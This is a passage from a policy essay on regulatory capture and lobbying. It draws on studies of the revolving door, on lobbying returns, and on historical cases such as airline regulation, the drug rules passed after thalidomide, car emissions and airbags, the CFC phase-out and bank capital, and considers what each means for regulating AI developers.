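Only the industry has to intend capture, so honest officials can still be captured. In the same book, James Kwak describes one form of this, "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's view of the world and believe they are serving the public. A regulator may also favour companies simply because it depends on them for technical information. Nolan McCarty argues that in complicated fields such regulation can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

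The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares between American states for forty years, is one of the best cases for capture. The public interest seems fairly clear, because passengers wanted safe flights at low fares, and a different agency was responsible for safety during the board's last two decades. In 1971 Stigler noted that the board had not allowed any new major airline since 1938. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and often charged about half as much for trips of similar length. This evidence supports the first two parts of the test well.

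There is also evidence that the airlines acted deliberately to shape their regulation. Their trade association lobbied for the 1938 law that created the system. In the early 1970s several large airlines got the board's permission to agree with each other to cut flights on some routes. Most large airlines later opposed deregulation, although United supported it.

It is harder to show how much of the board's policy the airlines caused. In the 1930s many politicians sincerely believed that unrestricted competition would ruin a young industry. The airlines also did not make large profits from high fares, because they spent much of the money competing through extra flights and better service. Carpenter and Moss think this case comes closer than any other in America to meeting their standard, but they too question the evidence for the third part. The industry's control also had limits, since Congress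 deregulated the airlines in 1978 despite the opposition.

The evidence of capture is much weaker in other famous cases. Historians often blamed established radio stations for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to make more frequencies available for broadcasting in 1927. According to Moss and Carpenter, there is essentially no evidence that the stations exerted improper influence, and listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many people said the oil industry had captured the Minerals Management Service. The industry did have influence there, but voters and legislators had also pushed the agency to favor the industry and given it two aims that were hard to reconcile, collecting revenue from offshore drilling and regulating its safety. An AI agency that had to both promote and police the industry could have the same problem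 without any lobbying.

A safety rule can be worth keeping even if the industry has captured the regulator. Suppose a rule prevents $500 million of harm a year and costs $200 million to obey and enforce, so the public gains $300 million. If industry pressure reduces the protection by $100 million, the public still gains $200 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If the pressure reduces the protection by $400 million, the rule costs $100 million more than the harm it prevents. This is strong capture, and the government should replace or abolish the rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare, but they base this mostly on American case studies.

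### The revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees. An official may be lenient towards a company that might hire her. Studies of three groups of American officials disagree about how often this happens.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other potential employers, and it was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. It also seems to have lowered the quality of patents, as measured by citations from later patents.

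Ed deHaan and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the prospect of a private job seemed to make the lawyers more aggressive, though the study found some evidence of leniency among those who worked in Washington.

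David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). More officials left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This suggests that banks were paying for knowledge of the rules, since one might expect more departures when enforcement was weak if banks hired officials as a reward for leniency. But the study compared staff movements with enforcement in different states and periods, so it can't show whether a particular official did a favour for a future employer.

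The hope of a private job could make an official stricter for two main reasons. A government lawyer who wins difficult cases instead of settling them cheaply shows law firms how good she is. Companies also pay more for people who understand complicated rules if breaking those rules is expensive. The first reason probably matters more to an individual, since one strict official can't do much to increase the industry's demand for experts.

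The type of work may explain why the studies differ. A securities regulator's lawyers argue against the law firms that may later hire them, and those firms get more business when the regulator is active. A patent examiner makes many decisions that attract little attention, and each approval directly benefits the applicant. An AI regulator could have staff in both positions. A tester who finds a dangerous ability that the developer missed shows a skill that every developer needs. But an official who quietly accepts a company's safety framework as adequate does that company a favour without showing any skill. Because there are so few frontier developers, that official may also have dealt with most of her possible future employers.

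The agency could check for favouritism by comparing how each official treated the company that later hired her with how she treated similar companies. An AI regulator would probably make too few decisions for this comparison to be reliable, so it would be better to have a second person review decisions in a company's favour.

### A race between learning and political power

When a technology is new, officials may know too little to write good rules, but by the time they have learned enough, the industry may be strong enough to stop them. Callander describes this as a race between the policymaker and a new interest group. His 2025 paper makes the argument without equations or data.

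Like Gans, he assumes that people learn about a technology's effects mainly by using it. In an invented example, officials will know enough to write a good rule once 100 million people use a new kind of AI, but the industry can block any rule once it has 60 million users. Halving the industry's growth rate would give officials more time, but the industry would still reach 60 million users first and could block the rule. To avoid this, officials would have to learn more from each user, for example through incident reports and audits, or the industry would have to gain less political power as it grew. The argument would be weaker if laboratory tests could reveal most harms in advance.

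Callander thinks an industry's political power depends on how many voters work in it or in related businesses, where those voters live, whether the public likes the industry, and how much money it has. A company can therefore be very profitable without being politically powerful. If its few thousand employees all live in one city, it can offer money to legislators elsewhere, but few votes.

Political power can also affect which technology companies develop. The first companies to succeed may lobby for technical standards that suit their own products. New companies then have reason to copy the established approach, even if a different one would be better, because the leaders can more easily lobby against an unusual product. If governments wrote AI safety standards around the methods of today's largest developers, a company with a safer design could find it harder to get approval.

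Callander's first remedy is to protect policy from the industry's market power by making an independent agency responsible for it. In the United States, the filibuster means that most laws need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, so an industry would struggle to get Congress to weaken the agency later. He would prefer a new agency for AI alone. Otherwise, Congress could decide in advance which existing agency is responsible, so that companies can't look for the one that treats them best.

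Central banks are encouraging evidence for this remedy. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, though this may be partly because voters who dislike inflation are more willing to accept an independent bank. A central bank's results are also easier to judge than an AI regulator's, because inflation figures are published every month and there is no comparable figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

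The record of American regulators is less encouraging. The Civil Aeronautics Board was also an independent agency, but it still protected the airlines. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, instead of depending on a yearly vote. But in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will. In 2025 a new acting director told staff to stop most of their work, and Congress cut the maximum amount the bureau could draw by almost half. Independence may therefore only delay political pressure. The filibuster also makes it harder to create an AI agency or to correct one that the industry has captured.

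Callander's other remedy is to keep the industry politically divided. A government could stop the companies with the most money from owning the businesses with the most workers or the most popular products. For instance, it could separate the companies that develop AI models from those that sell applications built on them. He hopes that rival companies would then reveal useful information by arguing against one another.

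In Stigler's trucking example, farmers who owned trucks opposed the railways, and states with more of these trucks had looser weight limits. But people without an organised group on their side played little part in the contest. Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan's *What Drives Deregulation?* (1999) found a similar pattern in banking. American states kept restrictions on bank branches longer where small banks, which the restrictions protected from larger competitors, were more numerous or financially stronger. The industry was divided, but for a long time the side that wanted less competition won.

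Division among developers is likely to help regulators most when the companies want different rules. One developer may support mandatory testing because it already tests carefully, while another opposes it. But developers that compete for customers can still lobby together if they would all benefit from lower penalties. Even when developers disagree, their advice may be self-interested, as in Callander and Li's model, so officials would still need evidence they could check.

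Breaking up companies also takes political strength, which a government may have lost by the time it sees the need. Meanwhile, some parts of the industry are combining. xAI's merger with SpaceX, for example, made an AI developer part of a company with factories, rocket launch sites and government contracts.

### Other ways to protect a regulator

A cooling-off period bars officials from working for companies they regulated for some time after they leave. Tabakovic and Wollmann's results support having one, since patent examiners were most lenient when firms were hiring. Requiring an official to step aside from a firm's cases once she is discussing a job there would not be enough, because much of the leniency benefited firms that never hired her. But a cooling-off period would weaken the incentive that seems to have made securities lawyers more aggressive.

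Banning officials from taking jobs at developers after they leave government could also make recruitment harder. An AI expert who earns $200,000 in government and could earn $1 million at a developer would lose as much as $1.6 million during a two-year ban. A government could limit the longest bans to officials who approve models or negotiate penalties, and pay them part of the difference in salary. Testers, who have less opportunity to do favours, could have a shorter ban.

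Independent funding can protect a regulator from a legislature that wants to cut its budget, but it can also make the regulator dependent on the companies it supervises if they provide the money. The Office of Thrift Supervision lived on fees from the American savings banks it supervised, and some financial companies could choose their regulator by changing their legal form. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the office in 2007. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. AI developers could safely fund their regulator only if the law set the fee and they couldn't switch to another agency.

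Resources and local interests can influence a regulator even when none of its officials is hoping for a job in the industry. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) compared federal and state officials who took turns supervising the same American banks under the same rules. Federal officials lowered a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state officials. The difference was related to the attention state officials paid to the local economy and, to some extent, to their resources, but the study found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. This is a reason to be cautious about leaving frontier AI regulation entirely to the states where developers are major employers and taxpayers. A second regulator elsewhere could check the first, but the two would compete for the same small group of experts.

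A regulator with its own experts has less need to rely on companies. Moss and Carpenter cite Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's finding that three American public health agencies had more independence from industry than the agency that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had developed their own scientific and technical skills. But they also differ from the gun regulator in their opponents and popularity, so the comparison doesn't prove that expertise made them independent. McCarty recommends careers and training that don't depend on the regulated industry. For AI, this could mean that testers can reach senior, well-paid posts without leaving government for a developer.

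One way to address Olson's problem is to pay a public advocate to represent people who each have little at stake. Many American states, for example, have an office that argues for households when electricity companies ask to raise their prices. Daniel Schwarcz's research, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, suggests that such programmes work best when the advocates agree on their aims and have both expertise and public legitimacy. A public advocate for AI regulation would need access to confidential test results, because otherwise the developer would know much more about the case. The advocate would also need authority to challenge a regulator's failure to act, because a regulator can protect an industry by never writing a rule. Courts usually find it easier to overturn an agency's decision than to force the agency to make one.

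## What lobbying buys: measurements from other industries

Companies and other organised groups spent $3.5 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2012, almost five times their annual spending on election contributions, according to *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013). The review describes lobbying as passing information privately to politicians and their staff. According to one study in the review, companies and trade associations accounted for more than 84 percent of federal lobbying expenditure, while membership groups formed around an issue or ideology accounted for 2 percent. The effect of this spending on policy is much harder to measure.

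### Why the effect is hard to measure

Companies lobby when a lot is at stake and they think they might win, so comparing policies that attracted lobbying with policies that didn't can be misleading. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) covers 538 energy proposals that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008. It groups the most active companies and associations into four industries: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. The table shows how often proposals became law, depending on which side those industries took.

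| Who lobbied on the proposal | Number of proposals | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 78 | 0% |
| Opponents only | 68 | 4.4% |
| Supporters only | 225 | 8.4% |
| Both sides | 167 | 13.8% |

Opposed proposals probably did better in these figures because companies ignore hopeless proposals and fight over the ones that might pass, not because opposition helps.

A company may also have advantages that don't appear in lobbying records, such as a factory in an important legislator's district. Spending by individual firms changes little over time, so researchers have few changes to compare with changes in policy. De Figueiredo and Richter cite a finding that a firm that lobbies in one year has a 92 percent chance of lobbying in the next. When both sides lobby, their efforts may cancel out, so an unchanged result doesn't prove that neither had an effect.

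A proposal can become law even after the bill containing it fails. In Kang's data, a tax credit for solar energy failed with one energy bill but later became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. In the study, 1.1 percent of bills passed, compared with 8.4 percent of proposals, because legislators moved proposals from one bill to another.

Successful opposition leaves even less evidence. About 72 percent of the proposals never reached the floor of either chamber. If a legislator drops an idea before introducing it because she expects a fight, the idea won't appear in the data. Kang accepts that the study can't measure this kind of influence.

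One solution is to find something that makes an organisation lobby more without affecting the policy in any other way. De Figueiredo and Silverman did this for American universities, which lobby for earmarks (money that Congress sets aside for a particular recipient). Universities negotiate with government agencies over how much of a research grant they may keep for overheads. A higher rate gives a university more reason to lobby, but the legislators who grant earmarks don't set the rate. Lobbying significantly increased a university's earmarks if its representative in Congress sat on a committee that allocates spending. Otherwise it had no statistically significant effect. But earmarks rarely have organised opponents, so winning one is probably easier than winning a fight over a safety law.

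### A small chance of a large saving

Suppose a rule would cost a company $500 million, and spending $3 million on lobbying would raise the chance of blocking it by one percentage point. The expected return is $5 million (1 percent of $500 million), for a net gain of $2 million. The campaign is worthwhile even though it would change the result in only one of every hundred such cases. If the rule would cost the company only $100 million, the same campaign would return $1 million on average, for a net loss of $2 million.

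A large lobbying budget doesn't prove that a company usually gets what it wants, because even a small effect can justify the expense. A rule that reduced OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by 1 percent would cost its shareholders about $8.5 billion, so a $10 million campaign would pay for itself if it cut the chance of the rule passing by only 0.12 percentage points.

Kang's results follow this pattern. Lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by an average of 0.05 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42. But the average proposal was worth more than $500 million to an industry that lobbied on it, so the average return on lobbying was between 137 and 152 percent. The coal industry, for example, spent about $292,000 on each proposal it lobbied on, and the average proposal was worth $802 million to it, so a change of less than 0.04 percentage points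 would have covered the cost.

These returns depend on a model, because companies disclose their total lobbying spending but not the amount for each proposal. Kang assumes that firms lobby only when they expect to gain, and that they keep spending until an extra dollar would bring back no more than a dollar. The model therefore guarantees a positive average return, and the data determine only its size. The model's estimates of what proposals are worth are more convincing. The sums that Congress had named for private companies averaged $736 million. Most of this money was for the renewable energy industry, and the model valued proposals that directly affected that industry at $770 million.

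A much larger estimate concerns the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited American greenhouse gas emissions through tradable permits. The bill passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that companies spent over $700 million lobbying on it, about 14 percent of all lobbying expenditure in 2009 and 2010.

*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) uses financial markets to work out which companies stood to gain or lose from a US climate bill. People could bet on whether the United States would pass such a law, and the price of a bet showed how likely they thought it was. If a company's shares tended to rise when the bill's chances improved, investors expected the company to benefit. The expected winners and losers spent similar amounts on lobbying, but the losers' lobbying was more effective.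 Meng and Rode calculate that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

An earlier study had estimated that the bill's failure would cost the world $467 billion in climate damage. Meng and Rode attribute 13 percent of that, about $60 billion, to lobbying. Meng estimated in *Estimating the Cost of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets and Lobbying Records* that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion. Thirteen percent of that is $19.5 billion, almost 28 times what both sides spent on lobbying.

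The bill might well have failed anyway. The Democrats lost the Senate seat that let them overcome a filibuster, President Obama gave priority to health care, and the Tea Party movement was growing. The 13-point estimate also depends on a model of how companies compete for influence. In Gabbatiss (2019), *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*, Meng and Rode say they can't tell from their data why the losers were more effective. The losers may have been better organised, better informed or lobbying on related issues as well.

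The difference between 0.05 and 13 percentage points arises partly because the policies differed. Most of Kang's energy proposals had little chance of passing, so opponents had little to gain by lobbying. Waxman-Markey had a real chance, and far more was spent on lobbying over it. The two models also differ. In Kang's, a tenfold increase in spending roughly doubles the effect. If that formula held for sums far larger than those in the data, an industry that spent $350 million against a bill otherwise certain to pass would reduce its chance of passing by about 4.5 points. A major AI bill is probably more like Waxman-Markey, while a technical clause in a long spending bill is more like the average energy proposal.

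Only about 10 percent of companies listed on American stock markets lobby on their own behalf, which is surprising if lobbying is so profitable. Kang suggests that many firms lack access to legislators or leave the work to others for the reason Olson gave. Neither reason would do much to keep a large AI developer from lobbying.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

Many lobbyists used to work in government. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) found that people with federal government experience generated 56 percent of the revenue of American lobbying firms between 1998 and 2008. Clients might value these lobbyists for their knowledge or for their connections. To separate the two, the study examined what happened to lobbyists who were former congressional staff when the politicians they had worked for left office.

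When a senator left office, the revenue of a lobbyist who had worked for that senator fell by an average of 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year. The fall was immediate and lasting. The lobbyist's knowledge of legislation is unlikely to have declined so suddenly, so clients had probably been paying for the connection. The fall was larger if the politician had sat on a committee with power over taxes or spending. For former staff of members of the House of Representatives, the average effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

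The study measures what clients will pay for access, which may be more than the access is worth. Investors seem to value lobbying too. In 2007 Congress passed a law tightening lobbying rules. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby the Most?* found that the more a company had lobbied, the more its shares fell around that time. But investors can also be wrong about what lobbying achieves.

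Legislators also want expertise. De Figueiredo and Richter describe evidence that lobbyists who specialise in an issue are more likely to get access to politicians from the other party. Expertise may be especially valuable in AI policy, because few legislators' offices have staff who can judge a claim about model testing. Independent advisers could supply that expertise, but a lobbyist who used to work in a legislator's office would still have an advantage.

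### The firms that lobby hardest

The lenders that lobbied most on mortgage rules before the 2008 financial crisis tended to make riskier loans. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) combined federal records of lobbying on mortgage lending and related securities rules with data on almost 9,000 American mortgage lenders. Lenders that lobbied made loans about 8 percent larger, relative to the borrower's income, than other lenders in the same city and year. Their lending also grew faster as they spent more on lobbying. In 2008, more borrowers were behind on their payments in areas where these lenders had expanded fastest.

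Lenders that lobbied only on other financial issues did not make larger loans relative to income. This suggests the result reflects an interest in mortgage rules, not just a general tendency of risky firms to be politically active. When states passed laws against abusive lending, lenders that lobbied more tightened their standards more than others did. They had apparently been taking risks that the new laws restricted.

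Igan and colleagues acknowledge that these findings don't prove lobbying caused the risky loans. Lenders that already planned to take risks had more reason to oppose strict rules. Igan and colleagues also note that 93 percent of the bills for tighter regulation between 1999 and 2006 never became law. That is weak evidence of the industry's power, because most bills fail. According to Kang, Congress enacted only about 4 percent of all bills and joint resolutions in 2007 and 2008.

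Even if the lobbying changed nothing, officials could have used it to decide which lenders to inspect. A company that spends heavily against a particular safety rule may be one that would have to change its behaviour to comply. An AI regulator could also use lobbying records to decide which companies to inspect, but it would have to adjust for company size, because large companies lobby more on almost everything.

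### The advantage of the status quo

Most proposals for change fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them. For their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues tracked 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington for up to four years each. They interviewed people on the different sides and recorded the efforts of nearly 2,200 advocates. According to de Figueiredo and Richter's summary, policies usually stayed the same, but when they changed, the change tended to be substantial.

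Money was a poor predictor of who won. The two sides usually had roughly equal resources, partly because each included a mix of companies, citizens' groups and government bodies. Among groups defending the existing policy, those with more resources were modestly more likely to succeed. However, an average over 98 issues may not apply to a safety rule whose supporters have no wealthy allies.

Baumgartner and colleagues explain why it is easier to defend a policy than to change it. Supporters of a change have to get busy legislators interested, while opponents benefit if nobody pays attention. Opponents can also emphasise that its results are uncertain. A bill has to pass every stage from committee to the president's signature, so opponents need to block it at only one.

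Suppose a bill has to pass five stages and has an 80 percent chance at each. Its overall chance of passing is about 33 percent. If opponents concentrate on one committee and cut the chance there to 40 percent, the overall chance falls by half, to 16 percent. If supporters concentrate on the same committee and guarantee that the bill passes there, the overall chance rises only to 41 percent.

Kang also estimates that lobbying against a proposal has more effect than lobbying for it. In the most favourable conditions for each side, $3 million spent against a proposal reduces its chance of passing by about 1.2 percentage points, while $3 million spent for it adds only 0.05 points. But the confidence interval for opponents runs from a reduction of 2.5 points to an increase of 0.1, and the difference between the two sides disappears when Kang uses another formula for the effect of spending. Meng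 and Rode's finding that firms that stood to lose from Waxman-Markey lobbied more effectively than those that stood to gain is better evidence, though it comes from a single bill.

When there is no AI safety rule, developers may do as they like, and those that oppose regulation can preserve that situation by stopping a bill at any stage. They can also easily argue that nobody knows how a rule would affect such a new technology. Once a rule is law, its supporters have the advantage. For example, a company that wants to override a state's AI law needs Congress to pass a new statute, which supporters of the state law have several chances to stop.

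This gives safety campaigners a reason to accept a modest law early, and opponents a reason to fight even a modest one. But a law that is hard to repeal may also be hard to strengthen, because legislators may feel that a weak rule has already dealt with the problem.

The advantage protects some parts of a safety system better than others. Opponents can cut a regulator's yearly budget, and a new president can cancel an executive order, without repealing any law. An expiry date also removes the protection, because the rule ends unless its supporters win another vote.

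### Voters, business and public attention

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 proposed changes to American policy from 1981 to 2002. It compared the opinions of people on average and high incomes, and the positions of major interest groups, with what the government did over the next four years. Once it accounted for high earners and interest groups, the study found that the views of average citizens made almost no difference. Business groups appeared to have more influence than mass-membership groups such as trade unions. Existing policy was also hard to change. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time.

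Critics have focused on the comparison between average citizens and high earners. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the method could underestimate the influence of average citizens, partly because the two groups' opinions were so similar. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien examined the same proposals and found that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 percent of them. When they disagreed, the rich got the result they wanted 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent.

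These criticisms leave the finding about business groups largely intact, but it has other weaknesses. Gilens and Page counted the major groups on each side of an issue but did not measure how much the groups spent or what they asked legislators to do. Business groups may also have supported proposals that politicians already favoured for other reasons. The results are consistent with substantial business influence, but they don't show how much of it came from lobbying.

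Businesses seem to have the most influence over rules when the public pays little attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared company takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted while the subject was technical and obscure, but lost much of this advantage when voters began to care about it.

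Of the 493 energy proposals in Kang's data that failed in 2007 and 2008, Congress passed only two in the following four years. Both were measures to prevent oil spills, and in the earlier Congress the energy industries had lobbied only against them. They became law in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Kang also tried to estimate the effect of public opinion on energy proposals in general, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether public opinion mattered.

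Public attention can also defeat an industry's lobbying even when no disaster has occurred. In January 2012 Wikipedia and thousands of other websites protested against two bills on online piracy that the film and music industries supported. Congressional leaders shelved both bills within days. But the protesters had wealthy allies, including Google and other technology companies, and were defending the status quo.

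Companies that lose the public argument over an AI safety bill can still try to weaken it through its definitions, exemptions and deadlines. To resist those changes, their opponents need lawyers and technical experts as much as popular support.

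## When governments have made large firms pay for safety

Industries sometimes fail to stop a law even when they have several chances to block it. American drug companies, carmakers, chemical producers and banks have all had to spend heavily on safety measures they had opposed. But governments took decades to act against cigarettes and leaded petrol, and the United States supervised offshore drilling weakly until a disaster in 2010.

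### Drug approval after thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating American drug prices in December 1959. His bill would have made drug companies prove that new drugs worked and, after three years, license their patents to competitors. According to Capital & Main, the companies argued that more testing would hurt patients by keeping drugs off the market, and that warning patients about side effects was the doctor's job. By June 1962 a Senate committee had badly weakened the bill.

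Thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took in Europe and elsewhere, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. It never went on sale in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could already refuse a drug on safety grounds, and Global Health NOW describes how one of its officials, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for more data. The company withdrew its application after the harm became clear. Even so, about 20,000 Americans took the drug in unregulated trials.

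The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962, and a stronger bill became law in October. According to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, companies now had to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked, as well as showing that it was safe. They also needed the agency's approval before selling it. Previously, a drug could go on sale if the agency didn't object in time. The FDA then reviewed older drugs, and by 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

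The thalidomide disaster won votes for a bill that Kefauver had written for another purpose. Proof that the drug worked as a sedative would not have revealed its danger to unborn children. Congress also dropped the bill's patent licensing provision, which may have been the companies' main concern.

Drug companies now pay for large clinical trials. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that developing an approved drug cost an average of about $2.6 billion, including failed drugs and the cost of capital, though they relied on confidential company figures. Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. Critics replied that the decline began before the law passed and also occurred in other countries. The law clearly changed what companies spent, but its net benefit is harder to establish.

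### Clean exhausts and delayed airbags

In 1970 the United States imposed two demanding rules on the same carmakers through two new agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to cut exhaust pollution, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sought to make cars protect people who didn't fasten their seat belts. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call this a nearly ideal natural experiment.

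The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 percent cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975 and in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Congress deliberately set limits that existing technology couldn't meet. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

A company could have to pay up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits, more than most new cars cost at the time, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004). Carmakers still won delays. The EPA set weaker limits for 1975, and in 1977 Congress postponed the full cuts in hydrocarbons to 1980 and in carbon monoxide to 1981, and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides. Some people suspected Chrysler of stalling, because it spent only 10 to 16 percent as much on emissions research as General Motors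 and Ford did, and a company that neglects research can truthfully tell the regulator that it isn't ready.

Even under the weaker limits, about 85 percent of 1975 models had catalytic converters, which turn harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. By 1981 the emissions equipment cost between $875 and $1,350 per car in 2002 dollars. Car prices didn't seem to reflect the full cost, though Chen and colleagues couldn't separate the equipment's effect on prices from the effects of oil shocks and recessions. They also describe an EPA comparison in which the agency's own forecasts were within about 20 percent of actual costs, while the manufacturers' ranged from 50 percent too low to 140 percent too high. According to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), today's cars are 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970.

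The safety rule took much longer. NHTSA told carmakers to install airbags or other automatic protection for front seats by July 1973. It then let them use a device that stopped the car from starting until people buckled up. Drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it. A timeline from the LSU Law Center shows that the Ford administration withdrew the airbag rule, the Carter administration issued a new one, and the Reagan administration withdrew that in 1981. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled the 1981 withdrawal illegal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *High court revives automobile airbag rule*. Airbags became common only in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

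David Gerard and Lester Lave attribute the difference to the agencies' power to postpone deadlines. The EPA could postpone its deadline by only a year, after which carmakers had to persuade Congress, but NHTSA could postpone its own. Lee and colleagues think this explanation neglects the technology. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, and airbags required carmakers and suppliers to work closely together. Patents for both emissions and safety technology rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s, so the safety rules may have encouraged research even while carmakers avoided installing the technology it produced. The two explanations are compatible, since an agency that can postpone a deadline is more likely to do so when the technology is difficult.

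In 1984 the US government offered to drop its new airbag rule if states covering two thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts. Carmakers funded a campaign for belt laws, and many states passed them, though not enough to cancel the rule. Kahane estimates in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* that safety equipment saved about 4,800 lives in 1984 and 11,300 in 1988, and attributes much of the rise to these laws. The industry's lobbying against an expensive rule had helped to spread a cheaper measure that saved more people. In 2012 belts saved about 15,500 lives and frontal airbags about 2,900.

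Kahane estimates that safety equipment saved a total of 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Carmakers installed some of that equipment voluntarily, so not all of those lives were saved by government standards. In *Cost Per Life Saved by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, Kahane (2004) found that the standards added $839 to the cost of a 2001 car. The main standards cost about $544,000 for each life saved in 2002, far below the $3 million that the government considered acceptable.

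### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the largest producer, asked for two or three years of research before any regulation and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. DuPont also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant danger.

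Some companies that bought CFCs began giving them up before the US government restricted them. In 1975 the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans, and others followed. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, years before anyone had seen a hole in the ozone layer. The ban left American producers with too many factories and low prices. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped to organise opposition. Public interest faded, estimates of ozone loss fell, and DuPont stopped paying for research on alternatives because customers wouldn't buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were legal.

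In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont's scientists concluded that growing production of CFCs would do significant damage, and its managers expected strict American rules. The company backed international limits in September 1986. Substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs, and few rivals could make them. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that international regulation gave DuPont a chance to replace a barely profitable business with a better one.

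In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. Falkner (2005) calls the agreement only a partial solution, and later revisions achieved much of the reduction. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making the most harmful CFCs. It was then selling $600 million of them a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. DuPont later described the decision as voluntary and based on the science. It did have new findings to respond to, but it also faced the threat of regulation and had a chance to profit, and it had ignored weaker warnings when neither was present.

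DuPont continued to resist deadlines that didn't suit it. The Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects failed industry predictions, quotes DuPont's testimony of January 1990 that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". A year later, DuPont executives were urging the EPA to go faster. The United States ended nearly all production at the close of 1995, six months before the deadline DuPont had warned against. Because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, expensive substitutes had little effect on its price. Electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them, so DuPont lost some of the sales it had expected.

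A UN-backed scientific panel reported in 2023 that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040.

### Bank capital after 2008

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses. If a bank has lent $100 and has $5 of capital, a loss of more than $5 makes it insolvent. In the 2008 crisis many large banks had too little capital, and governments used public money to rescue them.

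International standards agreed in 2010, known as Basel III, raised the high-quality capital that banks needed from 2 percent of their risk-adjusted assets to 7 percent. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, predicted that the reforms would leave the economies of the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3 percent smaller by 2015. An official group estimated a loss of about 0.2 percent after almost nine years.

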